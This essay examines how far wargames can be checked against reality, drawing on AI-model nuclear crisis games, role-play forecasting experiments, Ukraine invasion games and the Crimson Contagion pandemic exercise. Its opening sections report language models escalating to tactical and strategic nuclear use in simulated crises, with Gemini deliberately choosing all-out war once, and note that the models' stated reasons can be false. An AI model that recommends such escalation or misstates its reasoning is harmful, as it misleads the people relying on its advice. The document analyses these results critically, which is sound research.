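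The instructions may also explain some of the behaviour. Payne concludes that Gemini, which he calls "The Madman", embraced unpredictability, but he had told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 never described unpredictability as a strategy and Gemini did so on 29 per cent of its turns. Still, the instructions make it harder to separate a model's tendencies from the role it was given.

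### The 95 per cent figure

Commentary on the preprint often repeated one number. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, say that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 per cent of the games and strategic nuclear threats in 76 per cent. In Payne's summary of escalation, however, 95 per cent is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. At least one side did so in every game. For the higher levels, he gives a figure for each model:

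| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | Tactical use (450 or above) | Strategic threat (850 or above) | Strategic war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The two sets of figures can both be right because one counts sides and the other counts games. Each model played 14 sides, 12 against the other models and two in a game against itself. The percentages for tactical use therefore correspond to 12, 11 and 9 sides, or 32 out of 42. Those 32 sides could have been spread over as few as 16 games or as many as all 21. If at least one side crossed the threshold in 20 games, that would be 95 per cent of games.

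The definition of "use" is a bigger problem. Payne defines his categories by position on the ladder, and some of the rungs above 450 are threats, such as "Strategic Nuclear Threat" at 850 and "Final Nuclear Warning" at 950. A model that jumped straight to 850 would therefore count as having crossed the threshold for tactical use even if it never fired a weapon.

The counts also include accidents. Payne's program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent mistakes and technical failures, and did so at least once in 86 per cent of games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once.

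The 95 per cent figure is best read as the share of games in which at least one side reached or passed the rung for tactical nuclear use. That is a lot of escalation, but it does not mean that AI models choose to fire nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time.

### Why the models escalated

Panda, a nuclear policy researcher, and Reddie, one of SIGNAL's designers, think people have misunderstood what games between language models measure. In their view, wargames are meant to study human judgement under pressure. Games between language models produce data about the models, and they call it a "category error" to treat that data as evidence of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

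They also offer an explanation for the escalation. Language models learn from published writing, and the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat or stop a war after limited nuclear use. Governments add to the imbalance because deterrence requires them to sound willing to use their weapons. Officials express their doubts in private, so the models cannot learn from those doubts.

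This is plausible, but Panda and Reddie did not test it. Reddie also has a stake in games with human players, and part of the criticism applies to his own because people recruited through Mechanical Turk aren't presidents either. They share traits with presidents that a language model may lack, such as fear and fatigue, but these play little part in a five-round web game.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that the game may cause AI players to escalate. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. The states avoided war but carried out some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one state, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when League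 and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they acknowledge that this can't settle the question. Unlike in Payne's game, their players both set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the type of move separately. This would be an improvement because it would bring the strength of SIGNAL's design to games with AI players.

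Payne's games offer some support for the suggestion that giving players an objective is enough to produce nuclear use. In one scenario, a rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this as a reason to press its advantage. SIGNAL's human players also had a score to maximise. If the suggestion is right, the results of both games may reflect the games' incentives more than the players.

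League and Dawson disagree with Panda and Reddie about what counts as a wargame. They expect that people and AI systems will increasingly make decisions together, so they want to study both. If a government used a particular model as an adviser, a game with that model would be useful evidence about the advice it might give. The evidence would be much weaker after the model was updated or its instructions changed.

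### Comparisons with human experts

An obvious way to check an AI player is to put human experts in the same game. Max Lamparth and colleagues did this in 2024 with a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the national security experts, were very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario, and failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. In another study that year, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so their measurements are now mainly of historical interest, but the comparison with experts is worth repeating with each new generation of models.

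A good comparison of models with human players would look at more than average aggression. SIGNAL could serve as a starting point, since its human players used nuclear weapons in 73 per cent of games whether or not tailored weapons were available. A model that also averaged 73 per cent, but went from 50 per cent without tailored weapons to 96 per cent with them, would be a poor substitute for those players. Models could also be compared with people in other games, such as the one in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer used that game about cyber and nuclear weapons, with 580 players, to study whether uncertainty about new technology leads to pre-emptive attacks or to restraint.

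Even a model that predicted experts' choices perfectly would be wrong about real leaders wherever the experts differ from them. Suppose a model predicts an expert's yes-or-no choice in a game 90 per cent of the time, and the expert's choice matches a leader's in a real crisis 70 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the model matches the leader 66 per cent of the time. Researchers can measure how often the model matches the expert, but they have no way to measure how often the expert matches the leader.

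League and Dawson also suggest comparing AI players with mathematically optimal play and testing them on historical cases. A model that gets a past crisis right may only be reproducing the known outcome, because its training data covers the event. In Napoleonic games they ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation on the board.

### Why more AI plays do not solve the problem

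Language models can play hundreds of games in hours. This reduces sampling error, which is the error that comes from having seen only some of the possible plays. It does nothing about the error that comes from unrealistic players. The two combine as follows:

typical error² = bias² + p(1 − p)/n

Here n is the number of plays, p is the model's rate of nuclear use, and the bias is the difference between that rate and the rate for real leaders. Suppose a model uses nuclear weapons in 80 per cent of plays, and leaders in the same crisis would do so 10 per cent of the time. The typical error is 70.6 percentage points after 20 plays and 70.0 after 2,000.

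The 95 per cent confidence interval narrows from about 56–94 per cent to about 78–82 per cent. The result looks much more precise but is just as far from the true answer of 10 per cent. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

Using several models helps a little. If they disagree, as Payne's did, analysts know that the result depends on the choice of model, but they may agree because they all learned from much the same books. The models' explanations of their choices are also an unreliable check. Payne's models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, but League and Dawson warn that a model's stated reasons can be inconsistent or false.

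### AI judges

Designers can also use a language model as the umpire. In the preprint *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested how consistently AI judges rule. He had different judges rule again on 378 scripted actions from nine plays of an exercise about an AI incident, keeping each action's original roll of a 20-sided die.

In one case, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance of success and rolled a 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was free to set its own target, it chose 12 and added nothing, so the action failed on the same roll.

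When Epstein ran the same judge again, the judge changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes if it had to start from the rulebook's number, and 14 to 16 per cent if it could set the target freely. A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Successes rose by only 8, so checking only the success rate would have missed most of the changes.

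In a crisis game, changing one ruling can affect whether a threat works and therefore what every player does next. Epstein's results are a good reason to have an AI judge follow written rules and to run it more than once, although he measured consistency rather than accuracy.

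## Games compared with what later happened

An analyst can measure a game's consistency at any time, but its accuracy only when the real decision is on record. Such a record exists for a few games about human decisions. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting, ran experiments in which students acted out real disputes without knowing how they had ended. Marine Corps University in the United States played out a Russian invasion of Ukraine in the two weeks before it began, and US health officials rehearsed a flu pandemic a few months before COVID-19.

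### Acting out disguised disputes

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three ways of predicting what people in a dispute will do. He asked some people for their unaided judgement, asked game theorists for theirs, and had other people act the dispute out. He used six real cases:

- **Artists' Protest:** artists demanded financial support from a government, which gave in.
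- **Distribution Channel:** the Philco Corporation proposed a commercial partnership, which ended in a long-term commitment.
- **55% Pay Plan:** American football players and team owners fought over shares of revenue, and the players went on a long strike.
- **Zenith Investment:** managers at British Steel had to decide whether to buy new steel plants, and bought two.
- **Panalba Drug Policy:** the directors of Upjohn, a drug company, had to choose between the company's interests and those of people taking one of its drugs.
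- **Nurses Dispute:** nurses went on strike because management had offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had given intensive-care nurses and junior doctors.

Each role-player read a description of one role and adopted it before reading about the dispute. Groups of ten for Zenith and five for the nurses met and bargained, usually for half an hour to an hour, then marked the decision on a list that matched their own. If they ran out of time, they marked the decision they thought they would have reached. Nearly all the role-players were university students. Other people, also mostly students, read about the dispute and chose from the same list without role-playing.

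Green emailed 558 addresses to recruit game theorists, and 21 people sent back at least one forecast. The table shows how many forecasts were correct, with the percentage in brackets. The last row averages the six percentages. "Chance" is the probability of picking the actual decision from the list at random.

| Dispute | Role-playing | Game theorists | Unaided judgement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
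| Artists' Protest | 4 of 14 (29%) | 1 of 18 (6%) | 2 of 39 (5%) | 17% |
| Distribution Channel | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4 of 13 (31%) | 2 of 42 (5%) | 33% |
| 55% Pay Plan | 6 of 10 (60%) | 5 of 17 (29%) | 4 of 15 (27%) | 25% |
| Zenith Investment | 10 of 17 (59%) | 4 of 18 (22%) | 6 of 21 (29%) | 33% |
| Panalba Drug Policy | 63 of 83 (76%) | 16 of 19 (84%) | 23 of 68 (34%) | 20% |
| Nurses Dispute | 18 of 22 (82%) | 7 of 14 (50%) | 15 of 22 (68%) | 33% |
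| Average | 64% | 37% | 28% | 27% |

A single role-play was still wrong about one time in three. Running several groups helped, because in five of the six disputes more than half the groups reached the actual decision. In the other, the Artists' Protest, only 4 of 14 did, although 13 reached the actual decision or a similar one.

Green's statistical tests treated every forecast as separate evidence. But groups working on the same dispute read the same description, so wording that steers people towards the right answer would help all of them. Counting each dispute once is safer, and leaves six observations. Role-playing still leads on this basis, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. It leads the game theorists by about 27 percentage points on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 7 to 46, and unaided judgement by about 36 points, with an interval from about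 15 to 56.

### Criticisms, and how the disputes were chosen

Some game theorists thought the test was unfair. Most of the 95 who declined to take part said they were too busy, but eight said their speciality did not apply to these problems, six said game theory was the wrong tool for such problems, and four wanted more information. The economist Herbert Gintis told Green that predicting individual conflicts is "not what game theory is good at".

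Green replied that other researchers do claim to forecast conflicts with game theory. He also checked whether more experience or effort would have helped. Forecasts by people with more than ten years in the field were right 33 per cent of the time, against 39 per cent for those with less than five. People who spent over 40 minutes on a dispute were right 40 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for those who spent 25 minutes or less.

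The experts may not have used game theory at all. Green had economics students rate how far the experts' explanations applied it, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average was 2.2. His results are therefore better evidence about game theorists than about the theory itself.

Armstrong (2002) argued in *Assessing Game Theory* that the design favoured the game theorists. For example, they could skip disputes they found difficult, and nine of the 21 left some out. He also looked separately at the five disputes in which people with conflicting roles had faced each other, which excluded Panalba because every role-player there was a director of the same company. On those five, the game theorists were right 28 per cent of the time, no better than chance, while role-playing was right 61 per cent.

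Leaving out Panalba is sensible, especially because Armstrong made up some of its details to emphasize how extreme the case was. But he was not a neutral critic, since he had written four of the six descriptions and run the earlier role-playing experiments.

The choice of disputes matters more than either of these arguments. Green wanted varied, high-stakes cases that involved few decision-makers and that participants were unlikely to recognise. He says he neither sought nor avoided cases that resembled familiar game-theory models. But he took four from Armstrong's earlier work and did not sample from any wider list of disputes.

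In two of Armstrong's cases, unaided judgement did far worse than guessing. Only 2 of 42 people chose the actual decision in the Distribution Channel dispute, when random picks would have got about 14 right. People do this badly when the real outcome is surprising, and Armstrong found the two cases in a newspaper and a book of business case histories, which both tend to publish surprising stories. Armstrong's review, *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* (2020), reports similar results for five real situations, with role-playing right in 56 per cent of predictions and unaided experts in only 16 per cent.

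Role-playing beat unaided judgement by about 42 percentage points on Armstrong's four disputes, but by only about 22 on Green's two. In the nurses' dispute, 18 of 22 role-plays and 15 of 22 unaided forecasts were right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Role-playing might have a much smaller advantage on a sample of ordinary disputes.

Green ran a follow-up to find out whether the original study had put game theorists at a disadvantage, according to its journal version, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005). It covered eight conflicts, five of them from the earlier research, so it is only a partial replication. Game theorists were right in 31 per cent of forecasts, students using unaided judgement in 32 per cent, and role-players in 62 per cent (Green, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction,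 and Unaided Judgement*, 2004). The game theorists had lost their lead over students, while role-playing did about as well as before.

These experiments are the best evidence that acting out a conflict can reveal something that reading about it does not. They don't show that a wargame can predict what a president would do in a nuclear crisis. Every participant had a short list of answers that included the right one, and no such list exists in a real crisis. Most students can also imagine wanting a pay rise more easily than they can imagine being a president in that position.

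The experiments provide little evidence on whether choosing players to suit their roles would improve predictions. Eight Zenith groups gave the roles of chairman and finance director to people who called themselves natural leaders or good with numbers. Five of those eight groups were right, as were five of the nine that assigned roles at random. Two of the nurses groups consisted of experienced managers, negotiators and mediators. Neither reached an agreement in an hour and a half, although both correctly predicted what the agreement would be.

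### Playing the invasion of Ukraine in advance

Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 gave wargamers an unusual chance to test games about a war between large armies. Two forecasts made in the weeks before the invasion show why wargamers should assess errors about forces separately from errors about political decisions.

According to *War games* (Tollast, 2022), General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, warned on 3 February that Russia would overrun Ukraine within 72 hours if it invaded. American intelligence about Russia's intentions was good, but this estimate of the fighting was badly wrong.

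The Dupuy Institute's *The Russian Decision to Start This War* (2022) describes the opposite mistake. Its author had not expected an invasion because Russia lacked a clear advantage in numbers, the season was bad for an offensive, and Ukraine had had plenty of warning. All three points were correct, but Russia invaded anyway. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* finds that many analysts had similarly assumed that the high costs would deter the Russian government.

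In *The Wargame Before the War*, Lacey, Barrick and Barrick (2022) compare the four-day Marine Corps University game with the invasion. One of them had run the game, and the other two had played the Russian and Ukrainian forces. They published the comparison on 2 March, less than a week into the war.

| | In the game | In the war |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces** | | |
| Routes of attack | From Belarus, past Kharkiv towards the Dnieper, and out of Crimea | Much the same, with a harder push towards Kyiv west of the Dnieper |
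| Strikes in the first 24 hours | Aimed at Ukraine's air force and air defences | Almost the same number, spread over more kinds of target |
| Ukraine's air force | Virtually destroyed by day three | Still flying more than 30 sorties a day on day five |
| Ukrainian troops in the Donbas | Most retreated towards the Dnieper, and at least six battalions were overrun | Held much of the old front line near Donetsk |
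| **Will and political aims** | | |
| Russia's plan | Limited bombardment and a quick move on Kyiv, to force a surrender | Much the same |
| Ukraine's response | Fought hard | Fought hard, with President Zelenskyy's leadership raising morale |
| Foreign help | Not simulated | Weapons from several Western countries |

The most impressive match concerns Russia's political aims. The Russian player held back most of his firepower because he hoped Ukraine would surrender quickly, and the real Russian leadership seems to have reasoned the same way. Many Western analysts had expected Russia to begin with an overwhelming bombardment. Researchers at RAND concluded the following year that Russia had expected resistance to collapse. The match is a success for the game, although it comes from one player in one play.

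The routes of attack are weaker evidence, because Russian troops were already in Belarus, near Kharkiv and in Crimea by mid-February, and an analyst with a good map could have guessed most of the routes from there. Green could compare his role-players with chance and with people who only read the description, but Lacey and colleagues offer no such comparison for their game.

We can learn even less from Ukraine's resistance in the game, because an American player in a teaching game has little reason to surrender on the first day, whatever Ukrainians would do. Lacey and colleagues acknowledge that qualities such as will and leadership are very hard to assess before a war.

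The game's largest error about forces was in the air campaign. Its Russian side lost 30 to 40 aircraft and won control of the sky by concentrating its strikes. The real Russian forces were less focused. The right numbers of aircraft and missiles would not have fixed the error, because the game also needed to represent how badly one side might use them.

Lacey and colleagues scored their game generously. They say that almost everything in the war's first days either took place in the game "or was discussed at length among the players". Officers who talk about an invasion for four days will discuss many possibilities, most of which will never happen. If each one that does happen counts as a success, players who talk for long enough can be credited with predicting almost anything.

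They also compared the game with the war when it was still hard to tell what was happening in it. They treated early reports of heavy Ukrainian losses in the Donbas as a match for the retreat in the game, but Ukraine went on to hold much of that front. They reported that Ukraine had retaken Kherson, but Russia captured the city that same week and held it until November.

The game stopped before anyone could tell who was winning. Lacey and colleagues expected the Russian army to learn from its early failures and renew its advance, but about a month later Russia abandoned its attack on Kyiv. The team's next article, Modern War Institute's *Wargaming a Long War* (2022), calls the first game "remarkably prescient". But when the team began its second game, in the war's second month, it assumed that Russia would wear down Ukraine's army over four months and then occupy the whole country. Evidently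 the players had not learned from the first game how the war would go.

The second game changed their minds and, because it covered a full year, produced clearer forecasts. The players expected a stalemate in which Russia could not take another major city after Mariupol and Ukraine could not take back its lost territory. They were broadly right about Russia but wrong about Ukraine, which recaptured most of the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson in autumn 2022. The stalemate they expected better describes 2023, when both sides' offensives failed, as RAND's *Two Years After Russia Invaded Ukraine* recounts, so their forecast was at best half right for the year the game covered.

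### Curry's game and RAND's review

John Curry, a historian of wargaming at Bath Spa University in England, designed a game some weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. In *Ukraine 2022*, a blog post from 18 March 2022, he says the game matched the pace of the war and the difficulty of taking cities. He says professional games wrongly predicted that Ukraine would fall quickly, even though they had better designs and used current intelligence.

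Curry credits his use of history, including rates of advance from Trevor Dupuy's tables. Units in a city survived a hit on a roll of 4, 5 or 6, which halved their losses. Nobody knew how well a Russian unit would fight until it entered combat, and Russian supply was poor. These are all assumptions about forces. Curry's rules also set Ukraine's determination, because every player was on the Russian side and nobody had to decide whether Ukraine would keep fighting.

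He admits that his game may simply have been lucky. He wrote the post three weeks into the war and includes no results recorded beforehand. He also doesn't name the professional games, which may well be secret. His explanation is plausible, especially for city fighting and supply, but outsiders can't check how much better his game did.

Curry (2020) found similar neglect of supply in older games. In *Professional Wargaming*, he calculates that before the mid-1970s a Soviet offensive in Europe would have run out of supplies in three days if NATO had fought back. A Soviet tank division had about 250 supply vehicles at the time, compared with 1,500 by 1980. None of the games he could examine reflected the shortage.

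Before Russia invaded Ukraine, RAND had spent years running games about a Russian attack on the Baltic states. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) examines why Russian forces did so much better in those games than in Ukraine. Some of the reasons are that Russia's troops in Ukraine were less well trained and equipped than expected and had supply problems almost from the start, and that Russian forces in the games greatly outnumbered the defenders.

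Other reasons concern political aims. Russia invaded Ukraine with an army that was not ready for serious resistance, whereas RAND's designers had assumed that it would prepare properly for a war with NATO. Gentile and colleagues warn against assuming that Russia will make the same mistake next time. A designer who based a new game on the Russian army of February 2022 might correct an error about supply but misjudge Russia's intentions.

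The designers of another invasion game seem to have misjudged Russia's aims more directly. In *Ukraine War Game Reflection*, Kenwick (2024) describes taking part in the game at the University of Pennsylvania two years after the invasion. He found that its assumptions reflected American policymakers' concern, when the game was designed, about a limited Russian strike. Better data on tanks and missiles would not have corrected those assumptions.

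### Crimson Contagion and COVID-19

Crimson Contagion was a series of exercises that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran in 2019. City of Chicago (2019) lists a tabletop exercise inside HHS in January, another for Chicago and Illinois in April, and a seminar for federal agencies and participating states in May. The main exercise followed on 13–16 August. IEM, a contractor that worked on it, reports in *Pandemic Data for HHS's Crimson Contagion Exercise* that it covered 12 states and was the largest functional exercise HHS had ever run.

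In the Crimson Contagion scenario, tourists returning from China spread a new flu virus, H7N9, which entered the United States through Chicago. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) puts the toll at 110 million Americans infected, 7.7 million hospitalized and 586,000 dead.

The final version of HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) came out in January 2020, just as COVID-19 was spreading. The agencies in the exercise played themselves, which was a great advantage over a game in which students or officers imitate somebody else. They found that they did not agree on who would lead the response, and that states had no standard way to ask the federal government for supplies. There was not enough money for a severe pandemic, and manufacturers could not have met the demand for protective equipment. The report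 lists legal authority, funding and planning first among its findings.

The same problems appeared in the real pandemic. The federal government changed which agency was in charge in March 2020, and states competed with one another for masks and ventilators. *Biodefense* (2021), from the US Government Accountability Office, drew on earlier exercises and the COVID-19 response to show where preparedness needed to improve.

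HHS's findings matched later events because they described problems that already existed. If states have no standard form for requesting ventilators in August, they will still lack one in March unless someone writes it. The exercise could be right about these weaknesses without predicting anyone's choices. Officials could have fixed them whatever disease came next, but HuffPost, citing the New York Times, reports that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons.

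The findings were useful but not surprising. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* notes that reports after the 2009 flu pandemic had already raised concerns about the supply of protective equipment. *Simulation exercises and after action reviews* found that coordination and supplies were among the main problems in reports from 2016 to 2019 and again during COVID-19. If most exercises report poor coordination and shortages, most real emergencies will seem to confirm their findings.

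The assumptions about the disease should be judged differently because the designers chose them. IEM supplied made-up case data for the players to analyse. The 586,000 deaths were an assumption of the scenario rather than a finding of the exercise, so it would mean little if the real number had been the same. COVID-19 eventually killed more than a million Americans. The designers also chose the virus's Chinese origin, which was a natural choice because H7N9 had been infecting people in China since 2013.

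The designers also chose flu, while COVID-19 is caused by a coronavirus. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* suggests that years of flu exercises may have shaped what officials expected and left them less prepared for other viruses. This is a proposal for research, not yet a finding, but an exercise can expose a weak supply system and still make its players too confident about what kind of disease to expect.

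The scenario in the August exercise began 47 days after the first case in the United States, so the players skipped the weeks in which leaders had to decide how serious the threat was. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the same point was 7 March 2020, counting from the first confirmed American case on 20 January.

Much of the criticism of the real response concerns those weeks. The Democratic majority of the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2022) wrote that the government's initial actions did not reflect the severity of the crisis. The majority may have had political reasons to be harsh on a Republican administration, and Crimson Contagion could not have shown whether the criticism was fair.

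### Remembered games and forgotten ones

The best-known endorsement of wargaming comes from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War. In a 1950 speech at the Naval War College, he said that the college's own games had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks.

Curry compared the college's 1936 rules and scenarios with the war itself. Their designers expected a decisive battle between big-gun ships, fought mostly by day, with aircraft in a minor role. The real war had many smaller actions, often at night, and air power dominated it. The games also left out convoys, and the designers did not know about Japan's long-range torpedo. Curry cautions that rules do not show everything that happened in play, and the college may have chosen some unlikely scenarios on purpose. Nimitz's officers may well have learned a great deal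 from the games, but the games were clearly less accurate than his remark suggests.

People also tend to hear about a game only after it matches something. Suppose that twenty teams each run a game about a possible war, and each game has a 10 per cent chance of resembling the war that comes. The chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. Usually only a team whose game matched writes an article. A reader who sees only that article cannot tell whether the method was good or the team was lucky. The same will be true of any game about AI that seems to have predicted the incidents of 2026.

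In his collection of Cold War rule sets, Curry compared four games' estimates of the chance that a Soviet T-62 tank would hit and destroy a British Chieftain at 750 metres: 6, 50, 69 and 96 per cent. The games used turns of different lengths, which explains some of the variation but surely not all of it. Whatever the true figure was, at least one of the four estimates had to be within 22 percentage points of it, and that game's designers could have claimed success.

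Pandemic exercises raise the same problem. In 2016, British officials rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak and a flu pandemic, and an American exercise in 2018 simulated terrorists releasing an engineered virus. In 2020, the British flu exercise and Crimson Contagion, an American exercise held in 2019, made headlines as warnings of COVID-19. The British government kept the details of the coronavirus exercise secret until October 2021, so hardly anyone could count it as a successful or failed prediction.

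A complete list of exercises makes it easier to judge how likely one was to resemble a later event. *Exercise Crystal* describes every exercise in a World Health Organization series for the Western Pacific. The series ran 16 times between 2008 and 2024, and 11 of the scenarios involved respiratory viruses. With that many, some resemblance to a real respiratory pandemic was likely.

Misses are also easy to forget when they are part of a scenario's background. War on the Rocks' *How Does the Next Great Power Conflict Play Out* (2019) describes a Marine Corps War College game that began after Russia had seized the Baltic states and all of Ukraine. The organiser wanted to study a world war and was not forecasting these conquests. Still, nobody counts the assumption about Ukraine as a failure, while an equally brief assumption that Ukraine would hold out might now look brilliant.

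A fair count also needs a deadline for each game, because a game that looks wrong at one date can look partly right later. In 2020 Curry judged *Millennium Wars: Ukraine*, a commercial board game from 2003, "completely wrong" about the scale of the conflict that began in 2014. The game had about 150,000 Russian troops invading and NATO sending an equally large force. In 2022 Russia did invade with at least that many troops, but NATO sent none, so the game was by then half right.

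Success rates also mean little without a baseline. In the slides for a talk, *Can we wargame our way out of war with Russia*, Zwarts (2026) gives rates of 23, 55 and 75 per cent for how often wargames played in the war's first three months predicted Russian decisions. She does not say how many decisions there were or how often a simple guess would have been right. Norway's defence research establishment (FFI 2024) checked the clearest predictions experts had made in the media about the war. Someone who had always guessed "no change" would have been right about 80 per cent of the time, roughly as often as the experts.

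To calculate a success rate, researchers would need a list of games drawn up before anyone knew the results. Each entry would need a written prediction, a deadline, a rule for what counts as a match and a simple forecast for comparison. Curry has called for studies of large samples of old professional games, but most Cold War games about whole campaigns are still secret, lost or otherwise unavailable.

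Even with a complete archive, many games could not be compared with real events. NATO and the Soviet Union never fought the war that many Cold War games simulated, so nobody can say which games were right about how it would have gone.

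## Why weapons results can be checked and strategic results cannot

An analyst checks a prediction by comparing it with what happens. The comparison is worth much only if four conditions hold:

- Somebody can observe the outcome.
- The situation recurs, so the analyst can predict a case before knowing how it ended.
- The underlying relations stay stable, so a model that fitted past cases still applies to the next one.
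- There are enough cases to tell a good model from a lucky one.

Tank gunnery meets all four conditions, at least on a firing range. Campaigns partly meet them, and decisions to use nuclear weapons barely meet them.

| | A tank's hit rate | A campaign's losses | A decision to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable outcome | Yes | Mostly, though records differ on what counts as a loss | Use is obvious, but near-misses often stay secret |
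| Recurring situation | Yes, whenever the range is open | Rarely between the same forces | Few crises, all different |
| Stable relations | Yes, until the crew, shell or target changes | Partly, since weapons and tactics change between wars | Unknown |
| Enough cases | Hundreds of shots | A few wars, or many battles within one war | No use in war since 1945 |

### Three predictions compared

The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) defines validation as assessing whether a real quantity falls within some tolerance of the model's prediction, where the intended use sets the tolerance. Suppose a model predicts that a tank will hit a stationary target at 2,000 metres with 60 per cent of its shots, and the army buying the tank can accept an error of five percentage points. If the crew fires 400 shots and hits with 240, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from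 55 to 65 per cent, and the model passes. An army that needed the figure to within one point would have to pay for about 9,000 shots, which is expensive but possible.

Test firing establishes a weapon's hit rate on the range, but a RAND dissertation on weapons buying concludes that none of the Pentagon's current data sources adequately represents how weapons behave in combat. Weapons results are therefore only partly checkable, though exercises and past battles can narrow the gap between range data and combat.

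Forecasts of campaign losses are harder to check than weapons results. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* cites the official estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 American casualties. That was far too high, since the fighting caused fewer than 1,000. But Davis objects that critics of such estimates overlook the fact that many analysts presented their figures as upper bounds and warned that losses could be much lower if Iraqi morale, training and leadership were poor.

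That is a fair defence of the analysts, but it makes their prediction harder to test. An upper bound is proved wrong only if losses exceed it. The prediction "losses will be low if the Iraqis fight badly" can be tested only if somebody rates the Iraqis' fighting ability before the war, by some measure other than the losses.

Suppose historians agree on 20 crises since 1945 in which a nuclear-armed state might have used its weapons. None of them led to nuclear use. If the crises were alike and independent, the 95 per cent interval for the chance of nuclear use in each one would run from 0 to 17 per cent. If a game estimated that chance at 1 per cent and was right, the probability of 20 crises without nuclear use would be 82 per cent. If the correct estimate was 10 per cent, the probability would still be 12 per cent. The record therefore supports the lower estimate over the higher one but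 doesn't rule out the higher one. Over the next 20 crises, the lower estimate implies an 18 per cent chance of at least one nuclear use, and the higher estimate implies an 88 per cent chance.

The crises also differ from one another. Leaders who have studied the last crisis may behave differently in the next one, whereas publishing a tank's hit rate does not change how its shells fly.

### Hanley's kinds of indeterminacy

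John Hanley's paper for Downes-Martin and colleagues includes a table that sorts problems into four kinds by what stops an analyst from working out the answer in advance. The examples below are made up.

| Kind | What the analyst has to know | Example | Best possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | The starting state and the exact rules of change | A ship steams 300 nautical miles at 15 knots | One answer: 20 hours |
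| Statistical | The probability distribution | A tank fires ten shots, each with a 60 per cent chance of hitting | One distribution: between four and eight hits about 90 per cent of the time |
| Stochastic | The chance of moving from each state to the next, and how fast | A tank under fire may lose its tracks or blow up in any minute | One distribution for each moment |
| Strategic | Who the players are, and what each one wants, knows and believes | Two governments decide whether to back down | Usually several possible answers |

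Most combat simulations are stochastic. Koopman (1970), in *A Study of the Logical Basis of Combat Simulation*, argued that any such simulation that produces numbers does so by putting the battle in a certain state and applying a rule for moving to the next. Suppose that each minute a working tank has a 10 per cent chance of losing its tracks and a 5 per cent chance of blowing up, while a tank without tracks has a 20 per cent chance of blowing up. After two minutes, a tank that started in working order has a 72 per cent chance of still working, a 17 per cent chance of being without tracks and an 11 per cent chance of having blown up.

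This calculation assumes that only the tank's present state matters (the Markov property). A tank that has survived ten minutes of fire gets the same chances as one that has just arrived. Hanley (2017), in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*, points out that this rules out learning, although a real crew would by then have some idea where the fire was coming from.

Human decisions cause a further problem because they have no known probabilities. According to Koopman, a simulation is valid only if the modeller first removes them "by conventionalization", replacing each decision with a fixed rule. COMAND, the Falklands simulation, did this by sending the Argentine fleet back to port after the loss of one ship.

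Such conventions can dominate a model's results. Hodges describes RAND research on simple attrition models in which one side withdraws once the force ratio passes a threshold. Tiny changes in some inputs produced very different outcomes. The thresholds, which stand in for a commander's judgement, produce this kind of chaos. Hanley attributes it to Lanchester's equations, but the square law alone does not produce it.

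Strategic indeterminacy arises because the outcome depends on the choices of several parties who react to one another. Suppose two governments in a crisis can each stand firm or back down. If one stands firm and the other backs down, the first gets 1 and the second gets −1. If both back down, each gets 0. If both stand firm, they go to war and each gets −10.

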